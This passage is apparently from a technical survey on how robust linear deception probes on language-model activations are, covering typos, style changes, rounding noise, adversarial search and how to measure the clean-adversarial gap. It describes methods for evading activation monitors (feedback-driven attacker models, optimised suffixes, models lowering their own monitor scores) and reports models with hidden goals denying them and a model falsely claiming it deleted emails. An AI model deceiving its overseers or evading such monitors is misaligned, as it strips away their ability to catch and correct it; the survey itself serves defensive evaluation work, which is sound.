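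The coordinates of real activations are correlated and some vary far more than others, so the variation may effectively occupy far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. If it were spread evenly over 400, the ratio between the effects of aligned and random changes would be 20 instead of 64. The length ε is also meaningful only relative to the length of the activations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against changes to their hidden layers, activations with no upper limit became very large, which reduced the effect of a change of the same size. Anyone comparing margins across layers or models should therefore divide them by the typical length or spread of the activations.

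### What text can reach

The main objection is that an adversary who writes text can't add an arbitrary vector to an activation. The margin shows that a harmful change of length 1.67 exists, but perhaps no text produces it.

Let R(x) be the reachable set of an input x, the set of activations that the model computes for every version of x the adversary is allowed to write. The worst-case margin that matters in practice is the smallest margin over R(x), with each version labeled according to its own text. If an edit makes a deceptive reply honest, the probe makes no error by classifying it as honest.

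*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives the objection a mathematical basis. The paper studies steering, in which someone with access to a model's internals adds a vector to its activations. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations. The paper proves that, under realistic assumptions about how models are trained, almost surely no prompt produces a steered activation exactly.

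The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three small models, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. A token-by-token search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered activations. When they took the nearest available token at each step, they mostly recovered the original prompt.

Another of their tests shows that the difference can matter. They compared steering with a simple text-based attack on seven models, using 572 harmful requests. Both methods usually worked on six of the models. The seventh had been trained to resist changes to its activations, and the text attack never succeeded on it, while steering succeeded on 91% of the requests. If the same holds for probes, a probe that fails against arbitrary changes to the activations it reads might still withstand a particular kind of text attack.

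But the proof is about hitting one exact point. Fooling a probe is much easier, because the adversary needs only some reachable activation on the wrong side of the boundary, and half of activation space is on that side. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close reachable activations can come to steered ones. They also found that prompts containing many examples could get a model to answer harmful requests, as steering did, while moving its activations further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour can come from quite different activations.

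The reachable set is also enormous. Ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50 different texts, and the worst of many changes can be harmful even if a typical one is not. In the idealised model, a random change of length 49 moves an example at the deceptive mean across the threshold only about 1.4% of the time. The worst of 1,000 such changes, however, would typically lower the score by about 2.5, making the worst-case margin about −0.8.

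#### A safe but loose bound

Let ε be the largest distance from h to any point in R(x). The ball of radius ε around h then contains the whole reachable set, so the worst-case margin over R(x) is at least the ordinary margin minus ε. If the margin exceeds ε, no permitted edit can make the probe misclassify that input. Otherwise, such an edit may or may not exist, because the misclassified points in the ball may all be unreachable.

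*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. The method takes all the final-layer activations that bounded changes to an input can produce and encloses them in a larger convex set, which is easier to search. If the network classifies the whole set correctly, no permitted change can make it misclassify the input. The method flags every vulnerable input, but may also flag some safe ones.

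For a linear probe on text, the bound from the ε-ball can be too loose to be useful. If permitted edits can move an activation by 49, the bound for a typical deceptive example is 1.67 − 49, or about −47. The bound holds only if ε covers every permitted edit, and a tester who tries some edits and takes the largest movement will probably underestimate ε.

Restricting the adversary to fewer directions protects the probe less than one might expect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed that when the adversary can move only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d dimensions, the distance needed to fool a linear classifier grows by a factor of about √(d/m). An adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long. In the idealised model, that change has a length of 16.7, equivalent to a turn of about 15°.

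However, text doesn't move activations in random subspaces, and w isn't a random direction. For a difference-of-means probe trained on paired instructions, w is the average change in activation between the honest and the deceptive instruction. Text can therefore move activations along w, at least on average. We can't tell from the margin whether text can do so while the response stays deceptive.

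How hard a probe is to fool depends partly on how well w matches the property the probe is meant to detect. Suppose that property has a linear direction v, at an angle θ to w. A change that leaves v·h fixed can move the probe's score only through the part of w perpendicular to v, so its length must be at least the margin divided by sin θ to reach the boundary. At 30° that is twice the margin, and at 5° about 11 times. A better-aligned probe can therefore be harder to fool even if its margin is no larger. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes a related point about a linear classifier and a linear ground truth. If their directions are far apart, adversarial examples exist even when the classifier's margin is larger than the ground truth's.

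#### Subtracting a local penalty

Instead of a ball, a tester could estimate how far edits to a particular text can move its score. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, do this for paraphrases. They use a second model to judge how far a paraphrase strays from the original meaning, and allow a total drift of η. A matrix S(x) records how far paraphrases of x move the classifier's activation in each direction per unit of drift. Their adjusted margin is

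y(w·h + b) − η√(wᵀS(x)w).

The subtracted term is the largest change in score that a paraphrase within the budget can cause, assuming that activations respond linearly to small rewordings. If paraphrases moved the activation equally far in every direction, S(x) would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the term would reduce to ε‖w‖. In general, the penalty is large only if paraphrases of that text can move the activation along w. An input with a large ordinary margin can still be fragile if its wording is easy to exploit, and one with a small margin can be safe. (Dividing the whole expression by ‖w‖ turns it back into a distance.)

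Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the idea on FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text with a linear final layer, using 190 sentences that it classified correctly. For small artificial blends of tokens, the largest movement in any direction was typically about 11 times the largest movement along w. For real paraphrases, it was about 5 times. A bound based only on the total distance moved would overstate the threat by roughly these factors.

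Dividing the ordinary margin by √(wᵀS(x)w) gives the smallest drift at which the linear approximation predicts a changed decision. This number predicted well whether any of the generated paraphrases within a typical budget would change FinBERT's decision (AUROC 0.91), but in every case it underestimated the drift needed. At the largest budget, the approximation predicted that the decision could be changed for about 97% of sentences, whereas the available paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, changed it for only about 39%.

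The true share of vulnerable sentences could still be well above 39%, because a search can miss paraphrases that would change the decision. Finding one such paraphrase proves that a sentence is vulnerable, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a failed search shows only that the candidates it tried failed. If a search found no successful paraphrase for 300 randomly chosen inputs, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the same search would succeed on at most 1% of similar inputs, but a better search might succeed on many more. To rule this out, a tester would have to cover the possible paraphrases densely, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to reword the text.

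For a deception probe, the ball and the search can together bound the worst-case margin. The ordinary margin minus ε is a lower limit, and the smallest margin the search finds is an upper limit. The search would also need a separate check that each edited response was still deceptive, which is harder to establish than the sentiment of a financial headline.

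## Typos, rewording and changes of style

Most people who use a language model do not know whether a probe is reading its activations, but they change those activations when they mistype words, rephrase questions or ask for answers in a different style. An adversary can make the same changes and choose the most damaging ones, so a probe's worst-case error rate is at least as high as its error rate under these ordinary changes.

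### Rounding errors

Activations can change even when the text stays the same. The chips that run language models process several requests at once, and the batch size affects the order in which they add up long sums, which slightly changes the rounding. To test whether this affects probes, Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes on three models to recognise positive film reviews and spam messages, then varied the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic.

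With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. In the idealised model of the previous section, that is too little to carry a typical deceptive example across the threshold, even if all the movement were along w. Across all the changes Khatri tried, only 0.076% of verdicts flipped for probes applied to the last token of the prompt.

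Rounding matters more once the model starts to generate text, because it occasionally changes which token the model picks, making the two replies diverge. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 caused 25% of the pairs of runs to diverge by the twentieth token. At that position, 12.9% of verdicts flipped where the replies had diverged, but only 0.15% where they had not. Flips in the two directions were about equally common, so AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 and recall at 1% FPR by at most 0.34 percentage points. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than this, because they work at strict thresholds on harder data.

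A deception monitor usually scores replies, so running the same prompt twice can produce different replies and different verdicts. An operator who wants to check an alarm should rescore the stored reply instead of generating a new one.

### Typing slips

*Latent Undertow* examines changes people make unintentionally. Its probe detects malicious prompts rather than deception, including scam requests and attempts to override a model's instructions. But it is a linear probe on the same kind of activation, so a deception probe that reads a single token could fail in the same way.

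The researchers first measured how far a typo moves an activation. They took 100 prompts, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activations before and after in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, but its length barely changed. For comparison, the activations at the ends of two unrelated prompts were about 35° apart in the Llama model.

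The disturbance a typo causes in the activations fades quickly, falling below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A mistyped letter ten tokens before the end of a message turned the last activation by only 4.7°, but a wrong punctuation mark at the end turned it by 8° or 26°, depending on the mark. Two typos caused a disturbance 1.6 to 2 times as large as one did.

A large rotation can leave a probe's score nearly unchanged. To measure the effect on detection, the researchers trained a linear probe on prompts from 29 public datasets with 168,440 examples in total. The probe read the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of the Llama model. They then added about three errors (at most five) to each test prompt, including mistyped words, a misplaced capital and wrong punctuation. In a separate check, a language model judged that all three models understood prompts with such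 errors as the same request in 96% to 100% of cases.

| Measure | Clean prompts | Prompts with slips |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |

AUROC fell by 0.55 points on a scale of 100, while recall on malicious prompts at 1% FPR fell by 12 points, from 97.4% to 85.4%. The two falls are consistent with each other. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the same two AUROCs would imply a fall in recall from 96% to 87%.

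Resetting the threshold does not undo the loss, because the 85.4% was already calculated with a threshold that flags 1% of the edited harmless prompts. The loss occurs because some malicious prompts now rank too low. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score did not change, but one in twenty malicious prompts lost about 0.49 or more. A tester who looked only at the typical change would wrongly conclude that slips are harmless.

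### One position or many

A more complex detector did not help when it read the same last token. A small neural network lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe. Reading more tokens helped, but how much depended on where the slips were. The researchers compared the slips described above, mostly near the end of the message, with a harsher test that put a typo in every second word.

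| Detector | Tokens it reads | Recall lost to slips near the end | Recall lost to a typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | last one | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear probe on an average | last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with a plain average | whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Neural network with a weighted average | whole message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Neural network that picks the strongest signals | whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

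Averaging dilutes one bad token among many good ones. If half the words are wrong, a plain average includes all the damage, but a weighted average can give the damaged tokens less weight. Few users would mistype every second word, so the harsher test mainly shows that reading the whole message is not enough by itself.

Most deception probes average over the model's reply, which starts after the user's slips, so the direct effect on such a probe is probably much smaller than 12 points. Slips may also affect the probe indirectly by changing what the model writes. The judge found that the replies kept the same substance in 82% to 96% of cases with the ordinary slips, but in only 50% to 76% with a typo in every second word.

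*Latent Undertow* also tests two ways to repair a probe that reads a single token. The first is to train it on prompts with random combinations of slips, which raised recall on the edited test prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. That is still 3.7 points below the retrained probe's recall on clean prompts, and the trainer has to guess which slips users will make.

The second places about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and reads the activation at the end of that text, where the disturbance from a typo has mostly faded. The system discards the added text before the model replies, so it doesn't affect the user's conversation. The probe has to be retrained for this position. Its recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on edited ones. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

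Neither remedy deals with prompts from an unfamiliar source, which lowered the probe's recall far more than typos did. The researchers held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. On the seven held-out datasets that contain both harmless and malicious prompts, the original probe averaged 38.9% recall at 1% FPR without typos. The fixed text raised this to 47.2%, and adding typos then lowered it by 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned a mixture of the user's intent and surface features of particular datasets.

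### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar problem for deception. Kumar asked four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) factual questions, using a system prompt to make them either answer honestly or give false answers. A logistic probe on the last token of the response separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

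Kumar then applied the same probes to eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC was 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Because 0.485 is an average across styles, the probe probably ranked deceptive answers below honest ones in some of them.

Adding examples in four of the eight styles to the training data largely solved the problem. On the four styles left out of training, the new probes' AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. The averages before retraining cover all eight styles, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gain of this size. The larger model's extra fragility also disappeared, so Kumar attributes it to the narrow training data rather than the model's size.

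It is less clear what the improved probes detect. Kumar estimates that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not be deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. If the original probe could not distinguish those answers from honest ones, its AUROC would be at most about 0.86, even if it ranked everything else perfectly. An AUROC of 0.998 would therefore mean that the probe also gives high scores to correct answers written under an instruction to lie. It would be detecting the instruction more than the falsehood, so the recovery to 0.98 may not carry over to models that deceive without being instructed to.

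Style can also cause false alarms. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on replies that contain falsehoods but are not meant to deceive. Some were sarcastic, some came from a game of giving only wrong answers, and some were in the voice of an alien or a medieval peasant. In others, the model recited or translated a deceptive line supplied by somebody else. The probes often had high false positive rates on these tests. Adding varied styles to the training data would address this only if the data included harmless falsehoods labelled as honest.

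#### One direction or several

Kumar also asked whether deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. In one test, Kumar reduced the activations to their first k principal components, the k directions in which they vary most, and fitted a linear probe to those. With one component, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With five it was at least 0.908, and with ten at least 0.977. Kumar concludes that deception is spread over many weak features rather than captured by a single direction.

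The component test supports a narrower conclusion. A linear probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, w, and it reached 0.998. The test shows that w is not the direction in which activations vary most, and activations also vary with topic, wording and much else.

Kumar's better evidence against a single direction comes from testing probes on kinds of deception they were not trained on. The hypothesis required a probe trained on any one kind to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the others, and the probes fell short. For the two largest models, Kumar checked whether a poor choice of layer explained the shortfall. Correcting for this did not help, and gaps of 0.34 and 0.43 in AUROC remained. So one direction can separate honest from deceptive answers within one setup, even across many styles, but different setups seem to need different directions.

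The probes might simply measure the model's uncertainty about its next token, which might be higher when it lies. Kumar found that removing this uncertainty from the activations' signal lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Lost information or narrow training

A probe can fail on reworded text for two main reasons. The model's representation may have degraded, so its activations no longer separate the two classes well. Or the activations may still separate them, but in a direction the probe did not learn because its training data was too narrow. More varied training data would help only in the second case.

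To tell these apart, one has to train a new probe on the altered text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for factual truth in ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They altered true and false statements from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have"), and translation into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and flipped the labels to match. They then trained and tested a separate probe on each altered dataset.

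The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is only a proxy for how rarely similar text occurred in training. For an OLMo model with public training data, they confirmed that versions with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69).

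They fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means that even a probe trained on the altered text does worse as the text becomes less familiar. These are the slopes for the linear probe on five of the models:

| Model | Simple true/false statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
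| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1. The steep slopes for the 70-billion-parameter model do not necessarily mean that its knowledge is more fragile, because larger models tend to have lower perplexity on any given text, so the same fall in AUROC may be spread over a narrower range of perplexity.

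Still, the decline appears in both the Llama and OLMo models, and it does not depend on whether the model knows the answer. When the researchers kept only exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the slope for a nonlinear probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set. The decline is also not just a failure of probes, because when the same model was asked whether each simple statement was correct, it separated true from false less well as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64.

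Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to their training data. Heavy noise could also contribute to their result by removing information from the text itself. If typos make a city's name unreadable, for example, nobody can judge whether a statement about that city is true. The choice of probe could contribute too, because their probes read only the last token, where a nearby typo does the most damage according to *Latent Undertow*. Information that is missing there may survive elsewhere in the statement.

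#### Negation as a test case

Negation gives the clearest evidence for narrow training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. A probe cannot be wrong this consistently unless the activations contain the relevant information. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

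In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries tended to score false negated statements above true ones in two base models (models not further trained to follow instructions). It apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". The difference between the class means was −1.28 standard deviations in one model and −1.43 in the other, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 for normally distributed scores. Other probes separated the negated statements almost perfectly in the same models. After the models were fine-tuned on example answers, probes trained on the simple statements also ranked the negated ones correctly.

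Haller and colleagues' results agree with this. Their linear and nonlinear probes performed no worse on negated statements, because they had trained the probes on such statements.

#### Paraphrases

The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but the same probe's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

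Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depended on the wording of the training questions. But on four of the five models, it had an AUROC above 0.99 on exam questions from a different dataset, which share none of that wording. A probe that depended on the training wording should have failed on those questions too, so something else about the paraphrase test may have caused the failure. The probe may also be detecting something other than dishonesty, since Zolfaghari found that a probe could distinguish two versions of a model almost perfectly even when their fine-tuning data did not differ in honesty.

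In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers was much more robust. Its AUROC was 0.926 on new questions whose answers were reworded by templates such as "To be precise, [answer]". But adding an opening phrase changes the text much less than rewriting a question does, so this result does not establish how well probes work on real paraphrases.

#### Truth and instructed deception

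The table lists which experiments can distinguish between the two explanations. Only those that train a probe on altered text can show whether the information is still in the activations.

| Property | Change to the text | Probe trained on original text | Probe trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | typing slips | recall falls from 97% to 85% | recall of 94% |
| Instructed deception, 27B model | new styles | AUROC of 0.485 | AUROC of 0.983 on further new styles |
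| Factual truth, early layers | negation | AUROC near 0 | high AUROC |
| Factual truth | typos, word order, translation | not measured | AUROC falls as perplexity rises |
| Which fine-tuned version is answering | paraphrase | AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59 | not measured |

The first three rows support narrow training as the main cause. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites another case where probes still worked on their own domain after reinforcement learning changed the model, while deception probes from other domains got worse. The fourth row is the main evidence for degraded representations.

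Information about an instruction to lie could survive typos and other changes that disrupt a model's recall of facts. To judge whether a statement about a city is true, the model has to recall a fact from the city's name, and a typo in the name can interfere with that. The instruction, by contrast, stays in the context whatever style the answer takes, and the model can draw on it at every token it writes.

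But the experiments also differ in their inputs and models. Kumar's styles are fluent English, while Haller and colleagues' changes include noise and foreign languages. The one model family that both studies used does not show a clear conflict. For Gemma 3, Haller and colleagues' nonlinear probe had slopes of only −0.07 and −0.17 on the simple statements. Those flat slopes could mean that Gemma's representations are robust, or that the probes worked poorly from the start. The linear probe's slopes for Gemma were mostly exactly 0 with no error, as they would be for a probe that performed at chance throughout.

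A direct comparison would measure both properties in the same model under the same changes, using one probe trained on the original text and one trained on the altered text. An operator can run the same check on a single monitor. If a new probe trained on the altered text at the same layer and position does well on that kind of text, more varied training examples should help. If it does badly, the operator should try other layers or read more tokens before collecting more examples of the same kind.

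## Adversarially chosen inputs and the clean-adversarial gap

Typing slips and changes of style can lower a probe's recall even though nobody picks them for that effect. An adversary does pick inputs for that effect, so a probe that performs well on average may still be easy to defeat. The argument for judging a probe by its worst case has four steps:

1. A test average describes inputs drawn without regard to the probe.
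2. In use, some inputs come from a party that gains when the probe misses.
3. That party can concentrate on inputs with small or negative margins, however rare they are in the test data.
4. One miss can be enough to do the harm.

Suppose a probe fails on one kind of input that makes up one in a million test examples. Fixing the flaw would raise its accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, too little for any realistic test to detect. But an adversary who knows of the flaw can send only that kind of input, and the probe will catch none of it. Ordinary error rates also matter if the adversary can keep trying. If a probe misses 5% of deceptive responses, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.95^20).

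Few would dispute that an average describes only the inputs it was computed from. The rest of the argument depends on whether the deployment has an adversary, what that adversary can see, how text can change an activation, and the consequences of a failed attempt.

### What the adversary can see

An adversary who can't see the probe's weights or scores can't compute margins, and may do no better than guessing. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* tested how well this lack of access protects a probe. The probe flags high-stakes conversations, which could lead to serious harm or large benefits, and its average AUROC was 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data. Four language models acted as attackers. They knew the probe's purpose and learned after each round which of their conversations it had misclassified, but had no access to its weights or the activations.

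| Attacker | Misses, first round | Misses, later rounds | False alarms, first round | False alarms, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the attacker's attempts, and "later rounds" means the second half of each run. Before receiving feedback, no attacker got more than 12% of its high-stakes conversations past the probe. Feedback then helped three of the four considerably. Secrecy therefore helps only while the adversary cannot tell whether an attempt worked, and a monitor that blocks a message or closes an account reveals this.

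These rates may not carry over to a linear deception probe. The high-stakes probe was not a plain linear one, and its threshold was 0.5 rather than one set to give a 1% false positive rate. Another language model also labeled which conversations were truly high-stakes, and the researchers disagreed with some of its labels.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied scores that predict whether a model's answer to a question about an image is correct, and varied how much access the adversary had. A score supplied by a separate model stayed useful against adversaries who could not reach that model, got worse once they could query the model, and collapsed once they had its gradients. An operator who relies on limited access therefore has to keep it limited, which is difficult for anyone who deploys a published detector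 such as those of Cooney and colleagues.

### What text can do

Text inputs can produce only some of the possible activations, and an input that misleads the model need not mislead the probe. The best example is an early experiment on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a truth direction without labels. CCS pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities adding up to 1, with a penalty for assigning 0.5 to both.

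The researchers wrote four misleading prompts that asked for a wrong answer or mentioned one of the answers in advance. One prompt cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 85% to 27%, but the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model fell only from 81% to 80%. With that prompt, the probe and the model disagreed on 70% of questions, and the probe was right in 86% of those cases. The probe could evidently still extract the information needed for a correct answer from the model's activations.

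The researchers chose these prompts for their effect on the model's answers, though, and did not search for prompts that would defeat the probe. The robustness also varied between models. DeBERTa and its probes both fell below 31% accuracy when the prompt mentioned a wrong answer first. That is much worse than guessing on questions with two possible answers, so the prompt must have systematically reversed the signal the probes used.

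*Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Rahman and Alouani, February 2026) reports that optimised suffixes defeated linear probes almost every time, so restricting the attack to text gave almost no protection. However, these probes were designed to detect prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model retrieves), not deception.

The model might also try to lower its own score while it writes. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this without retraining in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They made eight open models repeat a sentence that a monitor flagged, told them to raise or lower the monitor's score, and showed them the new score after every turn. They tested six monitors, including one for deception. Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed in 20 turns. Qwen3.5-27B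 scored about one point higher on a 100-point scale when told to raise the score than when told to lower it. Reasoning before each repetition did not produce lasting control either.

The models had far more influence over their scores when they could choose their words. In a separate experiment with other activation-based scores, Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. With the sentence fixed, the largest effect on these scores was about 2 points. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as much as their own, so they had probably learned which sentences worked and did not need special access to their own activations.

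This supports the view that the limits of text matter, but only for models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. The deception monitor was also the weakest of the six, with an AUROC of about 0.71. The result doesn't cover models whose weights change because training penalises a high score.

### One miss and many tries

The 64% chance of a miss in 20 tries assumes that the tries are independent and that failures have no consequences for the adversary. If the probe always misses deception on 5% of topics and never misses it on the rest, an adversary who has to stay on one topic has only a 5% chance of success, however many tries they make. An adversary who can switch topics again has a 64% chance, and can keep using any topic that works.

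A failed attempt can also lose the attacker their account, if the operator closes accounts at the first alarm. If the probe's recall is r and tries are independent, an average of (1 − r)/r deceptive messages get through before the first alarm. That is 0.05 messages at 95% recall, 1.7 at 37% and 99 at 1%. Even a probe with 37% recall has a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm in ten deceptive messages.

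A defender can't fully use this advantage, for two reasons. With a 1% false positive rate, an honest user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, so an operator who closed accounts at the first alarm would lose most of its regular users. Alarms have to trigger a closer review instead, which costs money. An adversary who has found a reliable way past the probe also breaks the independence assumption, because the probe is little more likely to catch at least one of ten similar messages than to catch a single one. With a private copy of the model and the probe, an adversary can search for such a method without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

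The harm from a single miss depends on how easily someone can discover the deception and reverse its effects. When Gemini falsely reported in Zhang and colleagues' test that it had deleted a batch of emails, a real user could have found out by opening the inbox. A false report that a safety test had passed could lead to a decision that is much harder to reverse. An operator can reasonably judge a probe by how much deception it catches over a month when the reports concern emails, but for the safety test the operator needs to consider the chance of a miss on that one report.

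### Uses without an adversary

In some uses of a probe, nobody gains when it misses a deception. For example, a researcher might compare how often two models make false claims, or search old transcripts for examples to study. Average performance is then the right measure, provided the test data resemble the transcripts.

Auditing a model before release is a less clear case, because the auditor writes the questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues probed eight models trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. On five of the models, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The weakest result was 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

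Another of the eight models steered users towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt described them as enterprise customers. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, "believes" that it has no hidden goal, in which case not flagging the denial was correct. An auditor who tested only the free tier would still have missed the goal. No one was trying to evade the probe, so auditors need to look at the worst condition as well as the average one even when inputs aren't adversarial.

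### Measuring the gap

The clean-adversarial gap is the fall in a probe's measured performance from clean to adversarial inputs, with the probe and threshold fixed:

gap in AUROC = AUROC on clean inputs − AUROC on adversarial inputs

gap in recall = recall on clean inputs − recall on adversarial inputs

The example of two normal distributions, with means of 0 and 4 and a threshold of 2.33, shows how different these can be. Suppose an adversary lowers every deceptive score by the same amount and leaves the honest scores unchanged.

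| Fall in deceptive scores | AUROC | Gap in AUROC | Recall | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 95% | 0 points |
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.015 | 75% | 20 points |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.077 | 37% | 58 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 1% | 94 points |

A fall of 2 leaves an AUROC that many papers would present as a success, although the probe now misses most deceptive responses.

An adversary who simply picks the best of several attempts can widen the difference further. Suppose the adversary has k versions of each deceptive reply, with scores drawn independently from the deceptive distribution, and uses the one that scores lowest. The probe catches the reply only if all k versions are above the threshold. With 20 versions, recall falls to 38% while the AUROC is still 0.97. With 100 versions, recall is below 1% and the AUROC is still 0.91. The lowest of 100 deceptive scores is typically about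 1.5, which is below the threshold but well above the average honest score of 0. (Versions of the same reply would in practice have similar scores, which makes picking less effective. A search that learns from its failures would do better than picking at random.)

An adversary may also want to cause false alarms. If honest scores rise by 1, the FPR at the old threshold rises from 1% to 9%. If they rise by 2, it rises to 37%. A full report would therefore also give the gap in the FPR.

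Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared a linear probe's recall on unaltered and adversarially altered harmful requests. On unaltered requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.933, and at its fixed threshold it caught 89 of 100 harmful ones. An automated search then altered the requests in three runs of 100, and the probe caught none of the 300. The protected model gave harmful answers on 73% of attempts, compared with 74% without any safeguard.

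The clean figure of 89% was somewhat inflated. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold the probe flagged 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark. At a true 1% false positive rate on that benchmark, the probe would have caught fewer of the clean harmful requests, and the gap would have been smaller.

### When a gap is valid

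Three conditions make a measured fall in performance a valid clean-adversarial gap:

- the tester uses the same probe and threshold for clean and adversarial inputs;
- the tester states the budget, meaning what the adversary may change, by how much, in how many tries and with what knowledge;
- each response counted as deceptive is still deceptive after the change.

The same threshold has to apply to clean and adversarial inputs because an operator does not know which inputs come from an adversary. A result reported without the adversary's budget has no clear meaning, since an adversary with no limits could replace the whole conversation. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's measured strength applies only to the particular combination of safeguards, adversary and protected model tested, and should not be quoted without all three.

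The hardest requirement to meet is that the reply stay deceptive. Suppose a probe catches 95 of 100 deceptive replies, but flags only 60 after an adversary changes them. If 25 of the 40 missed replies and 5 of the 60 flagged ones have become honest, then 70 replies are still deceptive and the probe catches 55 of them, or 79%. The gap is then 16 points, but counting all 100 replies as still deceptive would put it at 35.

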